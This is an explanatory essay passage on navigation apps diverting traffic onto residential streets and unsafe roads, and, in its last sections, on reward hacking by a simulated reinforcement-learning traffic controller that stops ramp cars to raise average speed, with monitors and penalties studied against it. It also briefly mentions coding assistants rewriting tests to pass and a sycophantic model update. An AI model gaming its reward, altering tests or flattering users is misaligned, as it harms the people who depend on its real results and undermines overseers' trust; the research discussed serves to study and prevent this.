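| 50 | 19 min | 60 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 150 | 19 min 20 s | 40 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 250 | 19 min 40 s | 20 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 350 | 20 min | none | 10 seconds |

Until the street carries 350 cars an hour, the app correctly shows each driver that it is quicker than the highway. At 350, nobody's trip is shorter. The 300 diverted drivers take 20 minutes, as they would have on the highway, and the 50 local drivers each take a minute longer than before. Seven times as many cars now pass the houses.

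With x diverted cars, the total saving for all drivers, in seconds, is

x · (60 − 0.2x) − 50 · 0.2x = 50x − 0.2x²

This is largest at 125 diverted cars, when drivers save about 52 minutes between them. At 300 diverted cars they lose 50 minutes.

The example holds the highway trip at 20 minutes. In practice, each car that leaves a highway shortens the queue for those behind it. That helps if the side route bypasses the bottleneck, but not if both routes lead to it. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) describes a clear case at the Gotthard road tunnel in the Swiss Alps. The tunnel takes at most 1,000 vehicle units an hour in each direction, with a lorry counting as three. A driver who leaves the queue, cuts through the villages and rejoins near the entrance gets through sooner, but the tunnel admits no more vehicles than before, so other drivers wait longer. The same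 is true of Leonia's short cuts if the bridge itself limits the traffic.

Cars leaving a highway can also jam it. Suppose the signal at the end of an off-ramp lets 600 cars an hour through, and 400 normally arrive. If an app sends 400 more, the queue grows by 200 cars an hour. A ramp with room for 40 cars fills in 12 minutes, and the queue then backs up into the nearest lane of the highway. Drivers staying on the highway slow down too. The highway's reported travel time rises, so the app recommends the exit to more drivers. This continues until the local route is as slow as the highway.

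### The Berkeley simulations

Alexandre Bayen and his team at the University of California, Berkeley, found this kind of spillback in a simulation, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*. They modelled a freeway after an accident, first with no drivers using apps and then with 20 per cent using them. With the app users, queues at the off-ramps added to the congestion on the freeway, and the side streets and their junctions jammed too. Bayen cautioned that nobody had yet worked out whether apps that cause local trouble make traffic better or worse across a whole region.

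According to City Monitor, the team also found that more than 70 per cent of Los Angeles drivers without an app spent under four minutes of each hour on local roads, while about 75 per cent of those with one spent more than four. The difference is large, but a four-minute cut-off does not show how much extra traffic any particular street received.

A later simulation of the Mission San Jose district in Fremont tested many levels of app use. Commuters cross this district on Interstate 680, and some leave the freeway for local roads when it jams. The model covers 20.8 square kilometres and 4,397 stretches of road, two-thirds of them residential. It includes about 130,000 vehicles between 2 and 8 p.m., 62,000 of them passing through. The researchers calibrated the model with traffic counts from 83 detectors and with measured speeds.

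Some simulated drivers kept to their original route, while the rest could change route on the way, using travel times that the program updated every minute. The researchers raised the share of drivers who could reroute from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and ran each case three times. Delays and queues were smallest when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers could reroute. The network performed poorly when none could, and also when 90 or 100 per cent could.

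The researchers then modelled congestion as an epidemic that spreads from road to road. They used a single number to compare how fast jams spread with how fast they clear, with higher values being worse. It was lowest when 40 per cent of drivers could reroute. Based on the fitted rates, it was about 1.34 when half the drivers rerouted and 1.45 when all of them did. The researchers counted a road as congested whenever traffic fell below 90 per cent of the speed limit, so the number reflects mild slowdowns as well as jams.

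These results are good evidence that some rerouting helps drivers and that too much can hurt them. They do not show that 30 to 60 per cent is the right level for the district's residents, because all the measures concern traffic and most are averages over the network. The researchers' map of the busiest trip shows that when 30 per cent of drivers rerouted, some routes already ran along little-used local roads.

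### What travel time leaves out

*Traffic jam by GPS*, by Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), analyses 90 news articles about trouble that navigation technology had caused. The harms fall into four groups: congestion, damage, pollution and accidents. A route search that minimises one driver's travel time counts none of the following:

- Residents lose time, or cannot get out of their driveways.
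- Emergency vehicles arrive later. Leonia's officials worried about this for police, fire engines and ambulances. Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas cite a petition that makes the same complaint about villages near the Gotthard, where detour traffic also holds up buses and deliveries.
- More people get hurt. British research cited by City Monitor found that, for each mile a vehicle travels, pedestrians are 17 per cent more likely to be killed or seriously injured on minor roads than on major ones. For lesser injuries the difference is 66 per cent.
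- Exhaust fumes reach more homes, and buildings close to a narrow street can trap them.
- Noise disturbs people's sleep. One Londoner told City Monitor that neighbours had moved their bedrooms because car horns woke them every morning.
- Road surfaces wear out sooner when traffic is heavier than engineers designed them for, and the local authority usually pays for repairs.

News reports are good evidence that these harms happen, and they show what kinds of harm to look for, but they cannot show how common the harms are. Ninety articles might describe ninety troubled towns, or nine towns that each attracted ten articles. Reporters go where residents are angry, and Leonia drew far more coverage than a town that quietly put up with the traffic. A street where traffic rises from 50 to 80 cars an hour may never make the news, and neither will a street that loses traffic because an app sends drivers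 elsewhere.

The articles are also weak evidence about causes. A resident can see that the street is busier but usually can't tell which drivers are following an app, which have always known the short cut and which live round the corner. To find out, researchers would need traffic counts from before and after the apps arrived, on streets not chosen because of complaints, and the companies' records of the routes they recommended.

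### Cleaner air in Schattdorf

Rerouting does not always make the air worse for residents. Zeiter and colleagues studied six villages in the Swiss canton of Uri, on the approach to the Gotthard tunnel. They combined a traffic simulation with models of exhaust emissions and their spread to estimate the pollution at each resident's home. In Schattdorf, the largest village, they let some of the simulated vehicles choose a new route every six minutes.

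With no rerouting, the highest nitrogen dioxide levels at the homes were clustered in streets in the south-west of the village. When 5 per cent of vehicles could reroute at each interval, most of that cluster disappeared and the average level fell. Raising the share to 10 or 15 per cent changed little, because the vehicles with a quicker alternative had already taken it.

The cars in this test were already in Schattdorf and could not leave the simulated area, so the result applies to spreading traffic among a village's parallel streets and does not support bringing motorway traffic into the village. It comes from a single run, and Zeiter and colleagues chose the hour, 8 p.m. on a busy Saturday in July 2024, because it showed the effect clearly. The model leaves out wind and slopes, and nobody has checked its output against independent measurements in the valley. It also treats all nitrogen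 oxides as nitrogen dioxide, which may overstate roadside nitrogen dioxide three- or fourfold.

The same model shows worse results further up the valley, in Wassen, Silenen and Gurtnellen, where traffic pollution was much higher on the busy Saturday than on a quiet Wednesday in November. Detour traffic there passes close to homes, and where a village has only one main road, traffic cannot be rerouted onto parallel streets. In Schattdorf, pollution was nearly the same on both days because residents' weekday trips made up for the missing detour traffic. This comparison does not isolate the effect of navigation apps, because other traffic also differed between the two days.

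### Closures, slower streets and rules for apps

Leonia's ban depended on each driver's destination, which police could not tell by looking at a car. Eighteen officers could not have checked drivers on 60 streets for nine hours a day. The ban also shifted some of the burden to other people, though the evidence for this is complaints and predictions rather than counts of diverted cars. Residents of neighbouring Englewood told CBS News that the ban had disrupted their commutes, and Rosa said that without the side streets she had to sit in the traffic heading for New York. The transport commissioner expected the revised closures to create new traffic problems and hazards.

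Fremont kept its streets open to everyone but banned certain turns during commuting hours. Because a turn ban applies to residents and outsiders alike, police can enforce it without checking where a driver lives, and an app can store it as one rule for all drivers. But residents also have to take the longer route, and drivers may switch to the next street.

A slower signal can keep highway traffic off the street without police. In the example with the one-minute saving, an extra minute of red light on the street would make the short cut as slow as the highway, so drivers would have no reason to divert. The 50 local drivers would each lose that minute, or 50 minutes in total, the same as they lose when 300 outsiders fill the street. Drivers as a group gain nothing from the slower signal, so the only benefit is that 50 cars an hour pass the houses instead of 350.

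Physical changes to a street work in a similar way. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, suggests narrower streets, one-way streets and diverters, which are barriers that force cars to turn. These changes would make the route so slow that apps would stop recommending it. In late October 2026, New York City finished installing diverters at two junctions in north Brooklyn to stop drivers from speeding through the Greenpoint neighbourhood to avoid gridlock. Quigley (2026) reports in *North Brooklyn street redesign paves the way for NYC's 'low-traffic neighborhood' plan* that drivers soon smashed the diverters' plastic posts. The city replaced them, and residents added concrete planters. Brule (2026), in *'Sociopaths' Illegally Blow Safety Redesign Outside Greenpoint School*, calls the new layout mostly successful,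 although some drivers ignore it. After a few weeks, it is too early to know which streets the traffic has moved to.

Alpine authorities have tried to keep traffic on the motorway. Since 2019, the Austrian state of Tyrol, on the main route between Germany and Italy, has banned through traffic from leaving the motorway at certain exits on busy weekends and holidays. Police at the exits turn drivers back. Like Leonia's officers, they have difficulty judging where a driver is going, but they watch a few exits instead of 60 streets. Drivers wait on the motorway, and less traffic reaches the villages. Uri closes some motorway entrances and lowers speeds on the motorway. When an entrance is closed, drivers who leave the queue can no longer rejoin ahead of it, so they gain nothing from the detour.

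City Monitor describes residents in the United States who kept through traffic off their streets by reporting false accidents there to Waze. This may work for one street, but it sends the cars past other people's homes and makes the app's data less reliable for everyone.

Bayen suggested that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes, which would require rival companies to cooperate. Google replied in Route Fifty only that its algorithm takes many factors into account and that the company is always working to improve it. Apple did not respond, and Uber and Lyft declined to comment. Leonia's experience suggests that apps will respect a restriction once it is on the map, so a city with a valid turn ban or closure can change the apps' routes without a special agreement. A city has much less leverage if it merely asks the apps to avoid a public street that is legally open to traffic.

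French rules that took effect in 2022 forbid navigation companies from proposing routes that lead to mass use of secondary roads unsuited to heavy through traffic. A national rule avoids Leonia's problem of a small town regulating roads that the state controls, and it leaves residents free to use their own streets. But it is harder to enforce than a turn ban, because only many recommendations taken together can break it, and the companies hold the records that would show this. Google and Waze had released little of this data when City Monitor looked into it.

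## Diversions onto unsafe roads in storms and fires

The short cuts through Leonia mostly harmed the people who lived beside them. In a storm or a wildfire, a short cut can also harm the drivers who take it. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, wrote a fictional company incident report in which this happens on a large scale. Several of the faults that cause the traffic jam in the report also occur in real events.

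### Seven collisions and one county road

The imaginary company has just updated its navigation app. The new version slightly prefers routes with fewer turns, counts collisions that people report in the app or on social media, steers drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively, and shows them fewer alternatives. The company's tests looked good, and most users liked each change when they tried it separately.

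Then seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. The app diverts drivers onto a county road that gets little winter maintenance but is about 19 miles shorter than the next best way out. The company's data lists the road's capacity as 400 vehicles an hour, and a check in the app should stop diversions at that number.

The check counts each collision's diversions separately. The app attributes every diverted vehicle to one of the seven collisions, depending on where the driver started and is heading, and on this day each collision gets about a seventh of them. Each count can reach 400 before the check stops it, so the app sends

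7 × 400 = 2,800 vehicles an hour

onto a road that can carry 400, and all seven checks pass. Nothing in the software adds the seven diversions together.

Over two hours, the app diverts 5,000 vehicles onto a road that could have carried only 800 in that time, even in dry weather. At 25 feet each, the other 4,200 would fill about 20 miles of a single lane, though the jam in the story is 14 miles long. Many vehicles break down, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

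The figure of 400 is also wrong that day because it leaves out the weather. Suppose snow cuts the road's real capacity to 100 vehicles an hour.

| Limit on diversions | Vehicles sent per hour | Excess after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 400 for each collision | 2,800 | 5,400 |
| 100 for each collision | 700 | 1,200 |
| 400 for all collisions together | 400 | 600 |
| 100 for all collisions together | 100 | 0 |

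Correcting only the capacity or only the counting still strands hundreds of vehicles. Even the result in the last row assumes that the road stays open. If a lorry slides across both lanes, the right limit is zero, but the app in the story keeps sending vehicles because the county road has no phone reception and drivers stuck in the jam cannot report the blockage.

### Drivers sent off Interstate 80

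In late December 2021, a snowstorm closed an 81-mile stretch of Interstate 80 and about 50 miles of Highway 50, two major roads across the Sierra Nevada near Lake Tahoe. The New York Times' *Snow Closed the Highways. GPS Mapped a Harrowing Detour* (2021) describes how Google Maps led Wendy Becktold, who was driving from the San Francisco Bay Area to Reno, onto a mountain road that closes every winter. Many cars were behind her, and she concluded that the app was sending everyone the same way. A worker who was turning drivers back complained that they all kept showing him their phones.

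Other people posted screenshots of Google Maps and Waze directions over Henness Pass Road, which climbs to 6,920 feet. Nobody seems to have counted the cars, so the event shows that apps recommended dangerous roads but not that they overloaded any. A family of five got stuck for two hours on a dirt road near Reno after passing illuminated signs that told drivers not to use it. The sheriff's office blamed their GPS, but it was not clear which app they had used.

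The danger was already well known. Six days before Becktold's trip, *Washoe County Sheriff's Office warns drivers not to use Dog Valley Road* (2021) asked people not to detour onto that road or Henness Pass Road if the interstate closed. In an earlier warning, the office mentioned dozens of searches and rescues on the two roads since 2017.

Google told The New York Times that it was updating routes as quickly as possible with details from local authorities and was showing drivers a storm warning. It did not answer questions about its safeguards, including any warnings about winter closures or unpaved roads. Waze said its community of map editors was keeping the map current. By Wednesday, Google Maps marked Becktold's road as closed, but she said it had not been marked when she drove it on Monday.

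The same thing happens on other mountain highways. The *GPS Winter Use Warning* from Jackson County, Oregon, describes apps diverting traffic from a closed Interstate 5 onto a steep, narrow road 1,000 feet higher than the pass the drivers were trying to avoid. Large lorries also take this road, although the county bars them from it in winter conditions.

### The Los Angeles fires and the bridge in Hickory

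In December 2017, wildfires forced large evacuations in and around Los Angeles. Users of Waze and similar apps say in USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) that the apps directed them to neighbourhoods that the fires had closed. According to early reports, the police told motorists not to use navigation apps at all. A police spokesman corrected this in CNET's *California wildfires* (2017), saying that drivers could use the apps, but with caution anywhere near the fires.

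It is less clear how far the apps were at fault. Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017) reports that the police were not alleging a systematic problem, but also that officials at closed roads had to turn back cars that apps had sent there. The article is reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. A city councilman went further in a motion reported by Orange County Coast, saying that the apps had guided drivers into evacuation areas and caused congestion on streets that officials were trying to close. Such congestion is worse than an ordinary jam because residents may need the same streets to get out.

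Waze did not deny that its map had lagged behind the fires. A spokeswoman told Carrier Management (2017) that the company was in touch with the city's transport department and had marked about 150 road segments as closed, but that the fires were moving very fast.

The death of Philip Paxson in Hickory, North Carolina, involved a single car and no congestion. On 30 September 2022 he was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge into a creek, and he drowned. His family sued Google for negligence a year later, alleging that Google Maps directed him over the bridge and that people had told the company about the collapse. Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the bridge had fallen nine years before the accident and nobody had repaired it. The family also sued the owners of the private road, according to Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's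 *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement from the family's lawyers. If the allegations are right, the fault differed from the one at the imaginary ski resort, because a closure missing from the map was enough to kill someone, however little traffic the app sent that way.

### Why a dangerous road can look fast

A navigation app estimates the speed on a road largely from the phones of drivers already on it. If they are moving at 40 miles an hour, a 20-mile road takes 30 minutes. If no phones are sending data from the road, the app has to use another figure, such as the road's usual speed or its speed when empty. Either is a reasonable guess on most days, since a road without cars generally has no queues.

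During a fire or snowstorm, a road may be empty because it is dangerous. According to a report on the 2017 fires in the AI Incident Database, navigation apps often suggest roads that appear less busy, and did not seem to account for the possibility that the fire had emptied them. An app that uses only traffic speeds will send more cars onto a road because it is empty.

Missing data causes a separate error. The program may receive no data from an open but empty road, a closed road, or a road full of stranded cars without phone reception. If it fills the gap with the usual speed, it again treats travel times as fixed and estimates 30 minutes for all three.

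The Wyoming Department of Transportation (2024) explains in *WYDOT Widens Access to Road-Closure Data to Save Lives in Severe Weather* that apps generally rely on data from other users, so their information about little-used local roads may not keep up with fast-changing conditions. When a storm closes the interstate, drivers divert onto these roads, which are often in worse condition than the interstate and are the ones the apps have the least data on.

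Reports from users have a similar weakness. Google Maps asks drivers to confirm that a reported hazard is still there, and normally clears the report if nobody does, according to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026). This works on a busy street, but on a remote road nobody may pass to confirm a fallen tree, and the report could expire while the tree is still there. McNeal's article is about the opposite fault, a glitch in October 2026 that left old reports active for hours or even days, which could keep diverting drivers from a road that was already clear.

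Better data would not remove every dangerous recommendation, because travel time is a poor measure of danger. Suppose the highway will stay shut and waiting will cost a driver 6 hours. A mountain road takes 2 hours nine times out of ten, but the tenth driver gets stuck and needs 15 hours. The average is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 hours

so a program that minimises average travel time recommends the mountain road, even with perfectly accurate odds. It counts a night in a freezing car as 13 extra hours of travel. Unlike the noise in Leonia, this harm falls on the driver, who would presumably want the app to take it into account.

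### Guards for a diversion

The first fix for the imaginary app is to cap the total traffic on the road. Before sending another vehicle, the app should add the diversions from all the collisions to the traffic already there and compare the sum with the road's capacity. The same mistake can recur between apps, because three rivals that each obeyed a proper cap of 400 could still send 1,200 vehicles in total. Only the road authority, or an arrangement for sharing counts, could then enforce the limit.

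Capacity also has to depend on the weather, and in snow it may fall much further than the slower speed would suggest. If each car independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck, and one stuck car blocks the road, the chance of a blockage is about 10 per cent with 10 cars, 63 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 400. On such a road, the table's cap of 100 cars an hour is probably still too high, and a cautious designer would set it to zero.

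A lack of phone reports from a road can serve as a warning, but only where the app would normally receive them. If a road usually produces 12 reports an hour, arriving at random, the chance of getting none in an hour is about 6 in a million, so something has almost certainly changed. If it usually produces one report every two hours, the chance of getting none in an hour is 61 per cent, even on a normal day. This makes a lack of reports hard to interpret on the remote roads where it matters.

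The test works better during a diversion because the app has a record of the vehicles it sent. Suppose the county road takes 40 minutes and phones reconnect at the far end. If a hundred cars have gone in over the past hour and none has come out, the app can stop sending more without a signal from inside the jam.

Through closure feeds, road authorities send their closures directly to app companies, which then don't have to infer them from phone data. Wyoming has tried this after a long run of rescues. *Google Maps Keeps Routing People To Closed, Abandoned Road In Carbon County* (Orr, 2022) reports that so many drivers leaving a closed Interstate 80 ended up on County Road 401 that officials put up a sign on its gate that read "Your GPS is wrong. This road is CLOSED!!" During one storm in 2023, closures and bad detours led to 28 search-and-rescue missions in a neighbouring county, according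 to the state's transportation department. In 2024 the department announced that Google had agreed to take its closure data, including local closures reported by counties, and it hoped for similar agreements with Apple and others.

Travellers still try to bypass closed roads. On 28 November 2026, more than 30 tried to get round a closed stretch of Interstate 80 on County Roads 401 and 500, and none got through. Fedore (2026), in *More Than 30 Travelers Tried To Bypass Closed I-80 On Wyoming Backroads*, quotes the sheriff on the warning signs they had passed but does not report that apps sent them. An innkeeper in the same county said Google Maps had suggested an alternative route to her guests that day, into mountains where part of the highway closes for the winter. She persuaded them to stay another night. These accounts are too little evidence to judge the feed, which might have kept hundreds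 of other drivers off those roads. Nobody has published a comparison of rescues before and after the feed began.

A feed can also show open roads as closed, as Google Maps did with motorways across Germany in May 2025, at the start of a busy holiday. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* reports that drivers looked for other routes and congested them. Google blamed a technical issue and removed the false closures, according to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*. A cap on total diversions would have limited this congestion too, because it applies whether or not a closure is real.

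The last safeguard is a person who can stop a diversion. In the real events, the people who did this were mostly outside the companies: a road worker in the Sierra, officials at roadblocks in Los Angeles and the innkeeper in Wyoming. They reached drivers only after the app had diverted them. An employee with authority to close a road in the app could stop the diversion for every driver at once, but would need an alarm and time to respond to it. At 2,800 vehicles an hour, another 1,400 get through during a 30-minute response. A total cap of 100 an hour would reduce that to 50.

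Even with all of these safeguards, drivers will still want to get home. A route search returns the best route it can find, so designers have to include waiting as a possible result. California's transport department told The New York Times that it recommends staying put until the highway reopens.

### Whether to call it misalignment

The LessWrong contributor invented the ski-resort jam to ask whether every unwanted result from an AI system counts as misalignment, whatever its cause. In AI safety, a misaligned system is roughly one that pursues something other than what its designers or users intend. The example's wording closely follows OpenAI's explanation, in May 2025, of an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. There, too, the company's evaluations had generally looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

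The jam was arguably a case of misalignment, because the company wanted to get people home safely but built an app that optimised for short trips. This worked until the short routes were no longer safe. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* makes a similar argument about coding assistants. An assistant that rewrites a test so that its program passes may be able to write a correct program, but its training rewarded passing the test. Calling that incompetence would lead people to look for a more capable assistant, which would not help. Similarly, a faster route search would not have protected anyone on the county road.

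One argument against calling this misalignment is that the company did intend to respect the road's capacity, and its app included a check for this. The check added up the wrong things, the capacity figure had not been updated for the weather, and the phones were out of range. These are ordinary engineering faults, and if any wrong output counts as misalignment, then a broken thermometer is misaligned too. *Incident 155*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Sierra Nevada detours, files them under "lack of capability or robustness" and marks them unintentional, though this is only weak support because a program assigned those labels.

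Another suggestion in the thread is that the word should describe how developers test and understand a system, more than how the system behaves. The contributor replied by asking whether the jam had then happened because the company had a "poor alignment posture" towards its own software. The objection is fair, because testing four changes separately and never together is bad practice for any software, and a special term adds little.

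One way to tell an engineering error from misalignment is to imagine the same objective with correct code and complete data. The app in the story would then have accounted for the snow, the jam and the total number of diversions, and travel time alone would have ruled out a route with a night-long queue. By that test, the ski-resort jam was an engineering error. "Misalignment" better describes the case of the mountain road with an average of 3.3 hours, because the program had accurate odds and still sent one driver in ten into the snow. A closure feed or bug fix would not solve that problem unless somebody also changed what the program minimises.

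## A learned traffic controller that blocked a highway ramp

The ski-resort jam depended on a counting error, but a controller trained in simulation to keep highway traffic moving blocked a ramp without one. It stopped a car on the ramp and left it there, which raised the average speed, as its designers had asked.

The controller learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which a program observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The program then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward over time. The designer chooses the reward, which serves as the objective function, but doesn't tell the program how to earn it. If a car on the ramp happens to brake during training and the highway cars speed up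 as a result, the reward rises and the program becomes more likely to brake there again.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the experiment in Flow, an extension of the SUMO simulator. Cars from a ramp try to merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The learned controller drives the rest. It receives the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind each one, and it sets the acceleration of its own cars. The true goal was short commutes with little acceleration, but in this test the reward used the average speed of all vehicles in place of commute time.

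### Why stopping a car raises the average speed

While every car keeps moving, average speed is a good proxy for a short commute. Suppose 25 cars travel 2 kilometres at 20 metres per second. Each trip takes 100 seconds, and the average speed is 20. Now suppose five of the cars stand on the ramp while the other 20, with nobody merging in front of them, drive at 30 metres per second. The average speed is

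(20 × 30 + 5 × 0) / 25 = 24 metres per second

so the proxy has improved by 20 per cent. The 20 moving cars finish in 67 seconds, but the other five never finish. After an hour, counting only the time that has passed so far, the average trip has taken 773 seconds, and the figure is still rising.

The proxy fails because a stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount. If one of 25 cars travelling at 20 metres per second stops, the average falls by 0.8 metres per second, whether the car is stopped for a minute or a day. If the other 24 cars each gain more than about 0.83 metres per second, the average rises. The reward leaves out the delay to the people in the stopped car, which has no limit.

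Holding cars briefly can shorten the average trip. Suppose the five cars wait, then drive the 2 kilometres at 30 metres per second without slowing anyone down. The average trip takes 67 seconds plus a fifth of the wait, so it is shorter than the original 100 seconds if the wait is under 167 seconds. Ramp meters, signals that deliberately hold cars, rely on this effect, and the learned meter in *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives less reward as the ramp queue grows. A controller rewarded for short commutes might also hold cars for a while, but holding them too long would reduce its reward.

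### Larger controllers did worse

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes as the controller's policy, all on the same reward. The smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. The larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. They earned more reward than the smaller networks, but the average commute was much longer.

At a certain controller size, the average speed jumped and the score on the true goal dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to ice. An engineer who tested several smaller controllers and extended the trend would not have predicted it.

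Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of parameters in a network is only a rough measure of its ability, so they also varied how precisely a controller of fixed size could set the acceleration. With finer control, the reward stayed about the same and the true score fell. This supports the idea that greater ability made things worse, but both results come from small simulated roads and don't show how large a real controller would have to be before it started blocking ramps.

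The team tried four faulty rewards for traffic in all:

| Fault in the reward | Did the true score fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows that an imperfect proxy is sometimes good enough. Pan and colleagues give a real-world counterpart to the last row, a city that monitors speed only on its highways because measuring every road would cost too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

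The researchers also tested whether monitors could catch a bad controller without access to the true score. Each monitor compares the controller with a small one that people have checked and found acceptable, and raises an alarm if the two would act very differently in the same situations. For the reward based on average speed, the team had 23 controllers, and one researcher had labelled seven of them problematic. The best of three monitors gave a problematic controller a higher alarm score than an acceptable one in 71 per cent of comparisons, while the other two did so in 53 and 55 per cent. Guessing would give 50. The same methods reached 89 per cent on a simulated bottleneck, but they were not reliable enough here to prevent a controller from blocking the ramp.

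### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out two gaps in the usual description of reward hacking as a high proxy score with a bad result. First, the description would include a controller that lengthened commutes because its designer had rewarded long commutes by mistake, even though that reward was never a reasonable proxy. Second, the description needs a threshold for what counts as a bad result, because a controller that does a mediocre job hasn't necessarily hacked its reward.

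They fill both gaps by comparing the controller with a base policy, which here is ordinary human driving. Their definition has two parts:

1. The proxy correlates with the true goal across the situations and actions that ordinary driving produces.
2. A controller optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than ordinary driving does.

On the 2-kilometre road, ordinary traffic might average 15 metres per second on a bad day, 20 on a normal one and 25 on a good one, with trips of 133, 100 and 80 seconds. On those days faster traffic means shorter trips, so an average speed of 24 metres per second would predict a trip of about 83 seconds. That prediction fails when five cars are standing on the ramp, because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely and none of those days included such a case.

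The correlation between average speed and the true goal depends on which controllers' driving is measured. Laidlaw and colleagues sampled moments from a controller trained to imitate the human-driving model, and found that higher speed went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues had compared whole simulated runs of the controllers they were training, and found that average speed correlated negatively with the true goal, so by their measurement it was a poor proxy from the start. The two results are compatible, but they show that a designer who calls a proxy good has to specify the behaviour it was good for.

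The second part of the definition sets a fairly low bar. Suppose the controller holds the same five cars for two minutes every morning and then lets them drive at 30 metres per second. Those five drivers now take 187 seconds, but the average trip time falls from 100 to 91 seconds, so this is not reward hacking if the goal is a short average commute.

### A penalty for unusual driving

If the correlation breaks down in situations that ordinary driving rarely produces, a designer can penalise the controller for entering them. Laidlaw and colleagues train it to maximise

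proxy reward − λ · √χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the controller's driving departs from the ordinary. To calculate χ², take each combination of situation and action. If ordinary driving spends a share q of its time there and the controller spends a share p, the combination contributes (p − q)²/q, and χ² is the sum of these contributions.

Dividing by q gives a larger penalty to behaviour that is rare in ordinary driving. Suppose a ramp car can only be moving or standing, and ordinary cars stand 1 per cent of the time. √χ² is about 0.1 if the controller's car stands 2 per cent of the time, and 4.9 if it stands half the time. If ordinary cars stand only 0.01 per cent of the time, a controller's car that stands half the time gives a √χ² of about 50. In theory, behaviour that never occurs in ordinary driving has an infinite penalty.

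Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can give a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under ordinary driving, and measure improvements in standard deviations, a unit of how much each score normally varies. Then

improvement in the true goal ≥ (improvement in the proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a controller that improves the proxy by 0.9 must improve the true goal by at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.17. If it improves the proxy by only 0.7, the bound is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement.

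In the merge simulation, the penalty worked well. The scores below measure the true goal, in thousands, and closer to zero is better. Scores for trained controllers are medians of five training runs.

| How the cars drive | True score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Average speed, with the best penalty on unusual actions only | −1.29 |
| Average speed, with the best penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
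| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 |

A controller trained on average speed alone scored 25 times as far below zero as ordinary driving. With the best penalty, a controller still rewarded only for average speed closed about 84 per cent of the gap in score between ordinary driving and a controller trained on the true goal.

The third row of the table shows a simpler penalty, which compares the controller's actions with ordinary ones in each situation but doesn't account for how often each situation arises. It did nearly as well as the fuller penalty in the traffic task, but it is generally less safe because many small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, only the fuller penalty improved on the ordinary treatment, and it did so clearly.

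### Limits of the penalty

The penalty can be too weak or too strong. At 0.00004, the median score was −1.15. At 0.00001 it was −54.35, so the penalty had almost no effect. At 0.00002 the median rose to −1.35, but the scores varied so much between runs that the controller must still have failed badly in some of them. At 0.0002, the strongest setting tested, the score was −1.85, which is better than ordinary driving, but much of the gain was lost.

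Laidlaw and colleagues tested a range of strengths and reported 0.00004, which gave the best true score. Their formula for the strength multiplies the proxy's standard deviation under ordinary driving by √(1 − r²). That standard deviation was 0.0002 in this simulation, so the formula would give 0.00004 only if the correlation r were about 0.98. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a designer who needs a proxy usually can't measure the true goal during training, and therefore can't choose the strength by comparing true scores. The −1.15 is best read as what the method can achieve with good tuning.

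Liu and colleagues also found that controllers trained with the penalty still entered some situations that ordinary driving never produces. The penalty for these situations is infinite in theory, but in practice it depends on a second neural network's estimate of how unusual each situation is, and that network hadn't trained long enough to be accurate. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

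Liu and colleagues' own method trains the controller to do as well as possible on the worst of all the goals that correlate with the proxy to a given degree under ordinary driving. This again amounts to maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty, but the penalty grows much faster as the correlation weakens. Its weight is about 0.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 3.2 at 0.3. For the traffic merge, Liu and colleagues set the correlation at 0.3 without using the true score. Their controllers did better than Laidlaw's on the worst-case goals and remained competitive on the true one. However, they left out of the scores any runs in which a controller entered situations that ordinary driving never produces, and reported separately how often this happened. The worst outcomes are most likely in those runs, so the worst-case scores are probably somewhat flattering.

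A penalty for unusual driving also discourages unusual driving that would help. Suppose automated cars could merge at full speed by leaving smaller gaps than any human driver would dare to. If ordinary driving never includes such merges, the penalty rules them out along with blocking the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some cases a better policy exists and stays within situations that ordinary driving produces, but their guarantee can't confirm any improvement.

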